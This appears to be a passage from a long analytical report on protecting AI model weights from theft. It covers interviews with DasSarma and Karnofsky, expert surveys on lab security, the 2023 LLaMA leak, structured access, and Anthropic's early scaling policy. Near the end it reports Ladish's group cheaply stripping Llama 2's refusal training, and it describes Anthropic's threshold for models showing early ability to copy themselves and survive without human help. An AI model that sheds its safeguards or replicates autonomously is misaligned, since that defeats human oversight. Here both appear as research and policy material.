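When Wiblin asked whether anyone had ever stolen an AI model, DasSarma could not think of a case, though she noted that a victim might have kept the theft quiet. She recommended that labs assume someone will steal what they build, more as a way of thinking than as a forecast. For example, she put the chance that someone would steal a particular tool her nonprofit owned within a year at no more than 50 per cent.

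Her account was misleading about the size of the largest models. She spoke of weights that take up "a couple of gigabytes" and cost millions to produce, and 80,000 Hours' introduction to the interview described models of a few gigabytes that run on ordinary laptops. At two bytes per weight, a couple of gigabytes holds about a billion weights, fewer than GPT-2 had. GPT-3 took up 350 gigabytes. Wiblin was still using the small figure with Karnofsky in July 2023. Larger files are harder to steal, which is one of the few advantages a defender has, so the error makes theft of the largest models sound easier than it was.

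### Whether to train the model at all

DasSarma accepted that the difficulty of securing dangerous models was a reason not to train them. But she expected others to find them too attractive to resist, so she thought it worthwhile to develop defences anyway.

Karnofsky was more dismissive when Wiblin suggested that labs should not train the models, because even the greatest security effort in history might only raise the price of a theft to a billion dollars, which China could easily afford. Karnofsky replied that not training them was not much of a plan unless the whole world agreed to it forever. He had similarly told a reader who wanted AI companies to shut down that stopping only the more cautious ones would be worse than doing nothing.

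Karnofsky's answer is too quick. In the worked example, the careless thief has a powerful model in month three only because the careful developer trained one. If the developer had abstained, a careless rival would have trained its own by month twelve. Abstaining gives up the chance that a safe model arrives first, but it gives everyone else nine more months. If theft is nearly certain, those months may matter more than that chance. Karnofsky's case for building the model therefore depends on security having a fair chance of working.

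He did give reasons to think it had. A state that can afford a billion-dollar operation can still fail, perhaps several times, and each failure delays it by months. He also distinguished between stealing a model and stealing it without getting caught. If governments one day enforced rules on dangerous AI, they could also punish theft, and a thief who expected punishment might hold back. Both arguments are plausible, but neither had been tested on an AI lab.

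Wiblin's other proposal was to move the training inside the National Security Agency. Karnofsky thought that if the agency could be secure, a company probably could too, with a lot of effort. But the agency has no paying customers who need to reach its most sensitive systems from the internet. It has also failed to keep valuable files secret, whether through a break-in or some other way. Wiblin had told DasSarma that he knew of no successful break-in there, but in 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a collection of the agency's hacking tools. North Korea used one of them in ransomware that spread to 150 countries.

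### Starting years ahead

Karnofsky advised labs to start early, because he thought it could easily take years to build systems secure enough for very high-stakes AI. He wanted them to hire people to handle everyday security and others to experiment with "more exotic setups" that the labs might need once the incentive to steal had grown. Management should also decide beforehand when extremely costly measures would be worth it. A company that waits until it has a dangerous model will have to decide while competitors are catching up.

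The objection he heard most often was that security, unlike alignment, is an established profession, so a rich AI company can hire the best people when it needs them. Wiblin and Harris recorded his reply, which drew on Open Philanthropy's own search for a security specialist, a "hiring nightmare" unlike any he had seen. One professional he asked for leads laughed at him, because everyone asked the same thing and all the good people already had well-paid jobs with little to do. A small grant-maker's trouble hiring is weak evidence about what a company with billions could manage. His other point, that a new team cannot add security to a firm whose habits and systems developed without it, applies to rich companies too.

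He thought the effective altruism community had "screwed up by not emphasising security more". He could easily imagine a world in which people had spent ten years shouting about theft and only a few had worked on alignment. He wasn't sure that world would be better than the real one, but he thought a more even split between security and alignment would have been. Wiblin recalled raising the subject years earlier with Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, who had seemed sceptical.

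Karnofsky also looked to governments, although he was pessimistic about getting good laws soon. He liked the idea of a licence for very large training runs, and if it had only one condition, he wanted that to be minimum security. He added that governments should "arguably" treat all AI models as top secret and keep them on networks with no outside connection. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his playbook, because he wanted careful companies to be commercially successful, and a company under those rules could hardly sell access to its models. If the rules applied to every lab in a country, the careful ones would at least not fall behind their domestic competitors.

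### Reasons to strike first

Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and a colleague at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with emerging technology, argued that a state afraid of a rival's AI might prefer to destroy the project before it was finished rather than steal it. They called this a first-strike instability, by analogy with nuclear strategy.

A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows how it works. Suppose a state believes with probability $q$ that a rival's project will soon give the rival control over it, and counts that as a loss of $D$. An attack would stop the project but bring retaliation costing $R$ if the rival works out who was responsible, which happens with probability $r$. The state prefers to attack when

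$$qD > rR.$$

This calculation depends only on what the state believes, so the danger exists even if AGI is impossible. If $q = 10\%$, $D = 100$ and $R = 50$, the expected loss from waiting is $qD = 10$. A missile's origin is obvious, so $r$ might be 90 per cent, and the expected retaliation of $rR = 45$ outweighs that loss. If the rival has only a 10 per cent chance of tracing a cyberattack, the expected retaliation is 5, and attacking looks better than waiting.

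Miller, Peterson and their colleague added that small states can carry out serious cyberattacks, whereas nuclear weapons mostly belong to large states, and that a cyberattacker has a reason to frame someone else. They thought the resulting standoff could be less stable than the nuclear one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang later hoped that mutual sabotage would keep states from racing, but the threat of retaliation doesn't deter attackers who expect to remain anonymous.

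Karnofsky was more willing to see governments interfere with each other's projects. If a dangerous deployment seemed imminent, he saw monitoring and intervention abroad as one of the main hopes. He mentioned sanctions, cyberwarfare and even military attack as methods the United States might use against nuclear programmes. He accepted that governments might have to act on limited information. Under the first-strike argument, this is itself a danger, because a frightened government may attack a project that posed no threat.

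They also disagreed about how much had to change. Karnofsky thought much of the work was getting companies to do tedious things that security people already knew how to do. The Foresight group thought the foundations were unsound. They pointed to seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of its security, which withstood an attack by a team working for DARPA, the American military's research agency. But such a proof assumes that the chip behaves as described, and a manufacturer or a spy could have built in a backdoor. Hardware that outsiders could verify was too expensive to compete.

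They proposed growing a secure alternative alongside the old foundations until it could take over, because trillions of dollars' worth of systems already depended on those foundations. They expected the panic after a major breach to produce mostly changes made for show, so they did not count on one to speed up the transition.

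## How strategists and experts ranked security, 2022 to 2023

Karnofsky made security one of the four parts of his playbook. Evidence of how many other strategists and experts agreed comes mainly from two surveys and a widely read list of policy ideas. In the one survey with openly published results, each statement about lab security had the agreement of at least three-quarters of the experts who rated it. They were less enthusiastic about matching the security of intelligence agencies than about having a plan for cyberattacks. They also didn't have to say what they would give up for better security.

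### A shortage of goals worth pursuing

In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI governance and was struggling to spend its money well. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) recalled writing that it was hard to know which "intermediate goals" would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. They agreed on very little, and disagreed about whether faster AI progress would make a catastrophe more or less likely.

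Open Philanthropy already considered a few goals clearly worth pursuing, and one was to make more people aware of how hard it is to be confident that complex AI systems are safe and secure. That goal covers malfunctions as well as theft, and raising awareness is a modest aim. In a footnote, Muehlhauser also listed 17 possible layers of defence for a high-stakes AI project, without saying which mattered most. They included secure hardware for model weights, background checks, ways to detect supply-chain attacks, and procedures for deciding when to ask the host government for help.

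Open Philanthropy then commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it believed knew the field, and 107 replied. It asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals. It also asked for their overall plan for getting through the development of transformative AI, when they expected it to arrive, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

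The survey's answers on security would be valuable, because a question about funding is closer to a ranking than a question about what labs ought to do. But the public announcement doesn't list the 53 goals or their scores, so readers can't tell from it how many concerned security or how those compared with the rest. Rethink Priorities put a summary of the results in an online folder, at first for readers who requested access and later for anyone with the link, and asked all of them to follow its policy on sharing the contents. The answers predate ChatGPT, and a member of the Rethink Priorities team later commented that events since the survey had changed the field so much that readers might notice odd omissions.

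### Twelve ideas in no order

By April 2023 many people were asking Muehlhauser for policy ideas, and he published 12 for the United States. Three deal directly with keeping powerful models from spreading to people who shouldn't have them.

- The fifth would require "extra-stringent information security protections" for frontier models. These would cover computers, buildings and staff, and would apply during training as well as afterwards.
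- The eighth would pay for research on defensive information security. Muehlhauser thought even very broad funding would help, but that the government could also aim it at the systems that labs use to develop and run frontier models.
- The first would control the export of frontier models to anyone abroad. It would also restrict API access in some ways, to make distillation harder.

A government that wanted to limit the spread of a model would need both the export controls and the security requirements. Export controls bind companies that want to sell or send a copy abroad, but they do not prevent theft. Security requirements make theft harder, but a company could still sell the weights to a careless buyer.

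Security also comes up in the supporting ideas. Muehlhauser wanted a licence for developing frontier models, partly because security requirements would be hard to implement without one. He also suggested an antitrust exemption for labs that work together on safety and security, and clearer liability for harm caused by negligent security. At least half of the 12 ideas relate to protecting models. But he listed them "in no order", so the positions of export controls (first) and security requirements (fifth) don't show their priority.

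Muehlhauser did not fix the threshold for a frontier model, but gave the example of a model trained with as much computing power as $1 billion could buy in 2023. By outside estimates, GPT-4 had cost less than a tenth of that to train, so a rule with this threshold would not have covered what was then the best-known model. This fits his view that being able to slow AI down in a more dangerous future period mattered more than slowing it immediately. The list is therefore weak evidence of alarm about the models labs already had.

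He cautioned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, that none was original to him, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that the post "shouldn't" convince anyone. He also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, unpaid and without shares.

The list reached readers outside the field through *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. The economist Tyler Cowen could not tell how strict a standard Muehlhauser had in mind for several of the ideas, including the security requirements, or who would decide whether a company met it. He also asked what restricting API access would mean in practice, and whether Muehlhauser wanted to ban open-source models. The complaint about vagueness was fair. Ladish and Heim had been similarly vague a year earlier, when they called for extraordinary effort without describing it.

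### What 51 experts agreed to

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked what labs should do, whether or not a government required it. They invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society, and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated 50 statements from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2), or answered "I don't know". Twenty of the statements were optional, so fewer people answered them.

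The table lists the statements about information security, and some closely related ones, in order of mean score. "Agreed" is the share of everyone who answered who somewhat or strongly agreed. The last two columns compare mean scores among lab staff with those among respondents from universities and civil society.

| Place of 50 | What AGI labs should do | Answers | Agreed | Mean | Lab staff | Others |
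|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Incident response: "have a plan for how they respond to security incidents" | 39 | 97% | 1.74 | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| 15 | Espionage: "take adequate measures to tackle the risk of state-sponsored or industrial espionage" | 38 | 97% | 1.63 | 1.68 | 1.62 |
| 19 | Bug bounties: reward people who report unknown vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities | 51 | 94% | 1.50 | 1.62 | 1.36 |
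| 20 | Industry sharing: "share threat intelligence and information about security incidents with each other" | 38 | 92% | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.46 |
| 21 | Security standards: "comply with information security standards", tailored to AGI | 51 | 78% | 1.48 | 1.27 | 1.79 |
| 23 | Dual control: have at least two people make each critical decision about a model | 38 | 84% | 1.43 | 1.70 | 1.33 |
| 25 | Military-grade information security: security in proportion to a lab's models, "eventually matching or exceeding that of intelligence agencies" | 51 | 88% | 1.40 | 1.28 | 1.59 |
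| 32 | Background checks: "rigorous" checks on directors, senior executives and key employees | 38 | 82% | 1.33 | 1.62 | 1.17 |
| 33 | Containment: "contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities", for example by keeping them off networks | 51 | 80% | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| 35 | Tracking: have a system meant to "track all copies of the weights of powerful models" | 39 | 77% | 1.31 | 1.35 | 1.38 |

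The statement on military-grade security is closest to what Ladish and Heim had asked for, and its full wording gives defence against nation states as an example. Thirty people strongly agreed with it, 15 somewhat agreed, 2 were neutral, 1 somewhat disagreed and 2 strongly disagreed. One did not know, and the mean leaves that person out:

$$\frac{30(2)+15(1)+2(0)+1(-1)+2(-2)}{50}=\frac{70}{50}=1.40.$$

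The experts' average score for all 50 statements was 1.39, almost the same as their score for military-grade security. The five most popular practices were risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, restrictions on how people may use a model, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. All five scored higher than any of the security statements, though a thief who had copied the weights could ignore them.

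Among respondents with an opinion, about 90 per cent agreed with the statement on security standards (40 of 44), and about the same share agreed with the one on military-grade security (45 of 50). Standards had a lower share of agreement among all respondents mostly because 7 people answered "I don't know". The statement on standards named two examples, ISO/IEC 27001 and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that these were too specific for some respondents. If so, some leading experts on AI governance did not know the security profession's ordinary standards well enough to recommend them.

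Lab staff gave lower scores than the others to outside standards and military-grade security, and higher scores to dual control and background checks. It is tempting to conclude that they preferred measures they could run themselves to ones that would measure them against an outside benchmark. The numbers are too small to support this. None of the differences on single statements was statistically significant. For military-grade security, the gap between the two groups is 0.31 and its standard error is about

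$$\sqrt{0.25^2+0.13^2}\approx 0.28,$$

so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

Schuett and colleagues reported a significant difference between the groups across all statements combined, with means of 1.54 for lab staff, 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. They took this as a sign that people closer to the technology support the practices more. The detailed results in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* do not fit that claim well. Averaging the 50 published means for each group gives 1.42 for lab staff and 1.45 for academics, so it is safer to conclude that the groups largely agreed.

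### Why agreement is not a ranking

The rankings in the table are imprecise. The mean score for military-grade security has a standard error of 0.14, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.13 to 1.67. The means of 30 of the 50 statements fall within that range, so a slightly different group of experts might have ranked military-grade security well above or well below 25th.

Even an exact ranking of the statements would not show how much priority respondents gave security, because they did not have to choose between measures. A respondent could strongly agree with all 50 statements, and on average 85 per cent of respondents agreed with each one. Someone who would spend 90 per cent of a lab's safety budget on alignment and 1 per cent on security could give both the highest score. To find out how people rank security, researchers would have to ask them to divide a fixed budget, or to say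 how many months of delay they would accept for it.

The wording also made agreement easy. Few people would oppose "adequate" measures against espionage, though they might disagree about which measures are adequate. The word "eventually" lets someone endorse military-grade security while believing that a lab need do nothing about it for ten years. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that abstract statements had probably raised agreement, and that the survey did not specify when labs should adopt each practice. Respondents took a median of 11 minutes to complete the survey, or about 13 seconds per statement for someone who answered all of them.

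The survey also did not test whether labs could do what the statements described. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang later called security against a superpower implausible. An expert could share that view and still agree that labs should aim for such security.

The answers were anonymous, which probably made them more honest, since lab staff did not have to defend their company's existing practices in public. But they did not commit the respondents' employers to anything. Jason Clinton of Anthropic was among the respondents, and three years later his company declined to promise the fourth of RAND's five security levels unless the rest of the industry did the same. Participants in a workshop that accompanied the survey had warned that labs might give up profit for safety only if their competitors did too.

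### The same people again

Of the 51 respondents, 33 allowed Schuett and colleagues to publish their names. They include Muehlhauser, Karnofsky, Toby Ord and Tantum Collins, as well as Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's study of the release of GPT-2. Carl Shulman, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe are also on the list. They had helped to build the mathematical models of AI races that *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* relied on. Heim was one of the survey's seven authors, and they thanked Ladish for his suggestions.

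The survey is poor evidence that the warnings were correct, because many respondents had read the same essays and some had helped to shape them. The organisers admitted that they had probably favoured experts they already knew. No respondent listed government as their employer, and the survey did not record who had experience defending computer networks. The survey is better evidence of what people in and around the labs would accept. Twenty-five respondents worked at labs, and only three people in the sample opposed military-grade security.

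Respondents proposed 50 further practices, one of which was for labs to simulate cyberattacks on their own systems. Unlike most of the measures in the table, this would show whether a lab's defences worked.

### Two student proposals

*Securing Large AI Models Against Theft*, written around March 2023, is a 500-word memo addressed to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American agency that helps protect civilian networks. A student wrote it as a midterm assignment for a class at Georgetown University, and CISA had not asked for it.

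The memo also argues that an American company has little commercial reason to stop a thief who would use its model only in China, even if the theft did great harm to everyone else. The company never expected to earn much there, so it would lose few customers. The memo suggests that American limits on chip exports give China more reason to steal a trained model.

The memo's recommendations are much weaker than its argument. CISA would identify the organisations involved, look at ways for them to share information, study market failures, collect research and start drafting a report. None of this would require labs to do anything. The author called the recommendations "a bit milquetoast" and later replaced the memo with a new version.

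In the summer of 2023, three students on the Non-Trivial Fellowship proposed a security standard for frontier models. It would borrow tested practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including the rule that no one may handle dangerous material alone, and would be reviewed twice a year. Their plan was for three companies to adopt advanced practices by the end of 2025, the whole industry to commit by 2027, and governments to regulate by 2030. The students started with companies because they expected that to be quicker, but they thought voluntary rules would fail in the long run because any company could save money by quietly cutting back on security.

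The students' proposal won $17,000 in prizes, but they did not have time to do the survey of lab security they had planned next. They presented their standard as a way to carry out Muehlhauser's fifth idea and two of the statements that Schuett and colleagues had tested, "security standards" and "military-grade information security".

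## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in March 2023

In March 2023, nearly eight weeks before Schuett and colleagues opened their survey, someone posted the weights of LLaMA, the newest language model from Facebook's owner, Meta, on a public file-sharing network. Meta had been giving the model to researchers on request. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Nobody had broken into Meta, but people soon cited the leak in arguments both for and against guarding weights more closely.

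### From a request form to a torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Under the terms in Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), academics, industry laboratories, and people in government or civil society could apply for access, Meta would decide case by case, and the licence ruled out commercial use. Meta wanted researchers without large computing clusters to be able to study such models. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA*, reported that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3, a model more than 13 times its size, on most benchmarks.

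Meta did not check every applicant closely. One reader in the LessWrong discussion *LLaMA leak and whistleblowing in pre-AGI era* recalled writing "None" for previous publications on the form and still getting the weights very quickly.

On 3 March a torrent of the weights appeared on the message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. People who use a torrent download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and told The Verge that they matched. Meta would not discuss the source of the leak. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still thought its way of sharing the model was right.

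According to Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, the leaker had accidentally included a personal download link in the torrent, and the link still worked. Presser used it to download the models from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. At two bytes per weight, the four models total 236 gigabytes, which takes about 18 minutes to download at that speed. He told everyone about the link, and Meta closed it within two hours. He started work on a replacement and ninety minutes later had a full copy on a commercial storage service that charges nothing for downloads.

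Meta also sent GitHub, the code-hosting site, a copyright takedown notice, and the copy there went offline. Such notices work against companies that host other people's files, but they don't remove copies on private disks, and anyone with one of those copies can start sharing it again.

### What people built with the weights

LLaMA was hard to use at first. It had been trained to continue text, not to hold a conversation, and its larger versions needed expensive hardware. People outside Meta eased both problems within weeks.

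On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a laptop. It stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which cut the 13-billion-parameter version from about 26 gigabytes to just under 8. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) wrote that he had expected to wait a few more years before running a GPT-3-class model on his own machine. By 13 March other people had the smallest version working on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, though each token took 10 seconds or more. A lone hacker would have struggled to run a stolen GPT-3 in 2020, but by March 2023 a model with similar scores fitted on a laptop.

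Making LLaMA conversational was cheap. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and responses for less than 500 dollars. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on these examples in three hours, for less than 100 dollars. Five students on the team compared answers from the resulting model, Alpaca, with those from the OpenAI model without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's answers 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The team closed its public demonstration on 21 March because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

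On 30 March a group from several universities presented a second chatbot in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023). They had trained the 13-billion LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, at a cost of about 300 dollars. Meta had used 135,000 hours of processor time to train the original. At Presser's price of about 2 dollars an hour, that is

$$135{,}000 \times 2 = 270{,}000\ \text{dollars},$$

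or 900 times as much. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave Vicuna 92 per cent of ChatGPT's total score on 80 questions, in what the group itself called a non-scientific evaluation.

Not all of this resulted from the leak. The Stanford team worked under Meta's licence and asked Meta for guidance before releasing its modified weights, so Alpaca could have existed without the leak. The leak let people whom Meta had never approved use the same method.

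A Google researcher nonetheless treated the leak as a turning point in an internal memo, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The researcher argued that one person with a good laptop could now do experiments with language models that had once required a major research organisation, and that Google and OpenAI could not hold their lead. The researcher called Meta the "one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its model without pay. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo, and its claim that the best of these small models were already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT went further than the evidence. Even Vicuna's developers had found that it performed worse than ChatGPT, and they warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of coding and mathematics. But the memo does point to a problem for anyone who wants companies to prevent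 leaks, because a company that sells advertising rather than access to its model may lose little from a leak and may even gain.

### The senators' letter

In a letter dated 6 June (US Senate, 2023), Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to explain how the leak had happened. They were the two senior members of the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They granted that open models help researchers find flaws and can keep a few corporations from dominating the field. But they thought Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread, and they saw no sign that it had seriously assessed the risks.

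Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to track the copies. They also asked whether it had considered offering LLaMA through an API or in a restricted environment on its own machines. They wanted answers by 15 June. They complained that LLaMA would write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse such requests before releasing it, so a leaker had no such safeguards to remove.

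The senators worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They did not mention theft by a foreign government and had little reason to, since any government could download the weights by torrent.

Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak*. Later that month, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* described plans for a version that businesses could use. Despite the leak and the letter, Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July and published its weights.

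### Use without a copy

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) had already proposed in detail the kind of API access the senators asked about, in which developers let people use a model without giving them the file. This takes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model, since otherwise they could remove the use controls by retraining it.

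Shevlane doubted that a developer could get the same result by releasing only parts of a model. Researchers at Microsoft had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not generate any text or found substitute code online and could use the full model. Shevlane also argued against handing out files because the developer cannot take them back and recipients can pass them on, and Meta faced both problems a year later when LLaMA's weights leaked.

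Structured access would have prevented LLaMA from leaking the way it did, because no outside researcher would have held a copy. It would also have ruled out some of the research Meta wanted to encourage. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that answering some questions, such as whether a language model builds an internal picture of the world, requires the weights themselves. Shevlane had suggested that developers could use their own servers to run such tests for academics. That may work for tests the developer has anticipated, but it is a poor substitute for letting researchers try any experiment they choose.

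Structured access does not prevent distillation, as Eliezer Yudkowsky noted in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem*. Alpaca is a partial example, since it was trained on OpenAI's outputs but also needed LLaMA's weights as a starting point. Structured access also leaves a risk of theft. Shevlane's controls included strong defences against it, which matter more under his scheme than under Meta's because the only copies are on the developer's own servers. Ladish and Heim thought a state could reach those servers.

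### As evidence about theft

After the leak, Ladish wrote on Twitter, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". He blamed Meta's decision to share the model. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* argued that promises of safe deployment are lip service if the technology reaches the public some other way. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader expected that if a really powerful AI leaked, somebody would use it to build a malevolent system within an hour "just to see if they can". The reader preferred that such an AI have a single owner, whoever that was.

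The leak is good evidence that many recipients cannot keep a secret. Kapoor and Narayanan believed that thousands of people had access to LLaMA, and thought it very likely that at least one would want to leak it. The formula used earlier for the staff of a lab supports them. If each of 2,000 people has one chance in 1,000 of leaking the file, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

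$$1-(0.999)^{2000}\approx 86\%.$$

With 20 people, the chance of a leak is about 2 per cent. The number of recipients and the risk per person are invented, but the comparison shows why a lab that lets very few people copy its weights is less likely to have a leak than Meta was.

Factors other than the number of recipients also affect whether a model leaks. Another reader on LessWrong noted that OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model also available only on request, had not leaked. OPT-175B was nearly three times the size of the largest LLaMA, so far fewer people could have run it, which may have reduced demand for a leak.

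GAA's study of atomic espionage had suggested that people might steal AI because they believe software should be free. Kapoor and Narayanan offered the same explanation for the LLaMA leak, since many people in technology consider it unjust for companies to hoard models. They did not know the leaker's motive. The person who started the LessWrong discussion asked whether leaking an AGI could even be a moral duty if one company would otherwise use it to dominate the world. An employee who thought so would be an insider threat regardless of salary.

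The leak does not show whether a lab could resist a state, because Meta emailed out links to the files and the leaker had no defences to overcome. A state would probably also behave differently after stealing weights. Banerjee thought a government would be unlikely to publish them, because admitting the theft would damage its relations with the victim's country. The labs might also tighten their security in response, leaving the thief with only one chance. The LLaMA leak became public within days because the leaker wanted everyone to have the weights, whereas a state would have good reason to keep its theft secret.

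### As evidence about harm

Kapoor and Narayanan used the leak to question how dangerous released weights are. They wrote that slightly weaker models had been free to download for years and that, apart from a research study, they knew of no documented case of malicious use. They did know of students cheating, a science fiction magazine swamped with machine-written stories and a lot of search engine spam, but the people responsible wanted to save time or make money rather than hurt anyone. They suspected that a language model would not help propagandists much because writing lies was already so cheap. They proposed that people reconsider the risk if reports of malicious use were still conspicuously absent after a few months.

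The senators' letter, sent three months later, gives a rough idea of how people had used LLaMA after the leak. Blumenthal and Hawley had every reason to list the worst uses, but the only ones they could cite were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and the withdrawn Alpaca demonstration. Their examples of fraud and malware involved ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI had kept private. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view, at least for those months.

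But harm from a private copy is hard to observe. OpenAI can search its own records for criminals among its customers, but nobody keeps such records for a model running on someone's laptop. When a colleague raised this problem, Kapoor and Narayanan replied that software can detect machine-written text fairly well in bulk. Such detection helps against mass propaganda, but not against a single fraudulent email or a piece of malware.

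A low count of harms from LLaMA is also weak evidence about more capable models. Meta trained a version of Llama 2 to refuse dangerous requests, but Ladish's group cheaply removed that training. Ladish discussed two papers from the project, on the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, in AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024). The group retrained the larger version using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The project confirmed what Shevlane had written about retraining, but it did not measure how much damage anyone could do with the retrained models.

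By 2024 published models had come closer to Ladish's prediction about phishing. Meta tested Llama 3 405B, which has nearly six times as many weights as the largest Llama 2, and found that it could carry on moderately persuasive phishing conversations by itself in a simulation. It did about as well as OpenAI's closed model, GPT-4 Turbo, so a criminal would have gained little on this task by stealing GPT-4 Turbo. The test does not show how many criminals use Llama 3 405B or how much money they make.

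The argument about biological weapons also depends on what a model adds. Some fear that published weights could help someone start a pandemic. One reply is that only an expert could tell the model's true statements from its false ones, and such an expert would not need the model. This reply holds only while models make enough mistakes that users need expertise to catch them.

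## Security in the developers' first scaling policies, 2023

In the second half of 2023, months after the LLaMA leak, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a scaling policy promising stronger security once their models developed particular dangerous abilities. In 2022, Ladish and Heim had asked for extraordinary security without saying how much would be enough. The policies began to define what would be enough, but neither contained a firm promise to keep out a determined state attacker.

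### Two people for every decision

Anthropic described its approach to security before it had a scaling policy. *Frontier Model Security*, which the company posted on 25 July 2023, argued that labs must protect frontier models far better than companies normally protect commercial technology. Its main recommendation was two-party control, under which no employee has standing access to the most important systems. Anyone who needs access must give a coworker a business reason, and the access expires after a limited time. Anthropic wanted this rule for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, and thought even a small lab could manage it.

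In the earlier made-up example of 31 people with access to the weights, two-party control would cut an attacker's chance of compromising enough of them from 80 to about 46 per cent. If only three people had access, the chance would fall from 14 per cent to less than 1 per cent, so the rule works best when few people can make or approve requests. The calculation assumes that an honest coworker always refuses a bad request, but a busy one may approve it without looking.

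Anthropic also wanted labs to apply two existing standards for secure software, SSDF and SLSA, to their models. Together these would give each model a chain of custody, a record that lets people trace it back to its developer. The US government could require both in its contracts with AI companies and cloud providers. After a 2021 executive order led to similar requirements for ordinary software, companies invested heavily to keep their federal contracts.

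In the post, Anthropic did not tie any of these measures to a dangerous ability or name any attackers it would defend against only later. It said it was still introducing the measures, but gave no deadline and no consequence for missing one.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous germs. An ASL describes how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs, whereas RAND's security levels describe how strong an attacker the defences can withstand. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, which required defences against opportunistic attackers.

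A model would move to ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of somebody deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already make possible. It would also move to ASL-3 if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic planned to test for this second ability with tasks such as writing a simple computer worm, and a model that passed half of them would reach the threshold. It would pass a task by succeeding once in ten attempts, so a model that succeeded 7 per cent of the time would have about an even chance of passing. Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low to get a warning before the ability became reliable.

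Anthropic assessed roughly what a thief could get a model to do. It counted any ability that further training could bring out for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost, and gave no credit for training the model to refuse harmful requests. For a model as expensive as GPT-4, 1 per cent would be about 780,000 dollars, far more than Ladish's group had needed to remove Llama 2's safeguards.

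Anthropic promised that before it trained an ASL-3 model, its security would be strong enough that "non-state attackers are unlikely to be able to steal model weights" and states could not steal them "without significant expense". Non-state attackers included terrorists, hacker groups and industrial spies, but a footnote excluded about ten groups with the resources or backing of a state. Anthropic left stronger measures against those groups and against states to higher safety levels.

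Anthropic expected AI to increase the danger from non-state attackers first, which is a sensible reason to deal with them first. But it gave no figure for "significant expense". A theft that cost a state $1 million might count as expensive, but would fail Brundage's later test if training an equivalent model cost $78 million.

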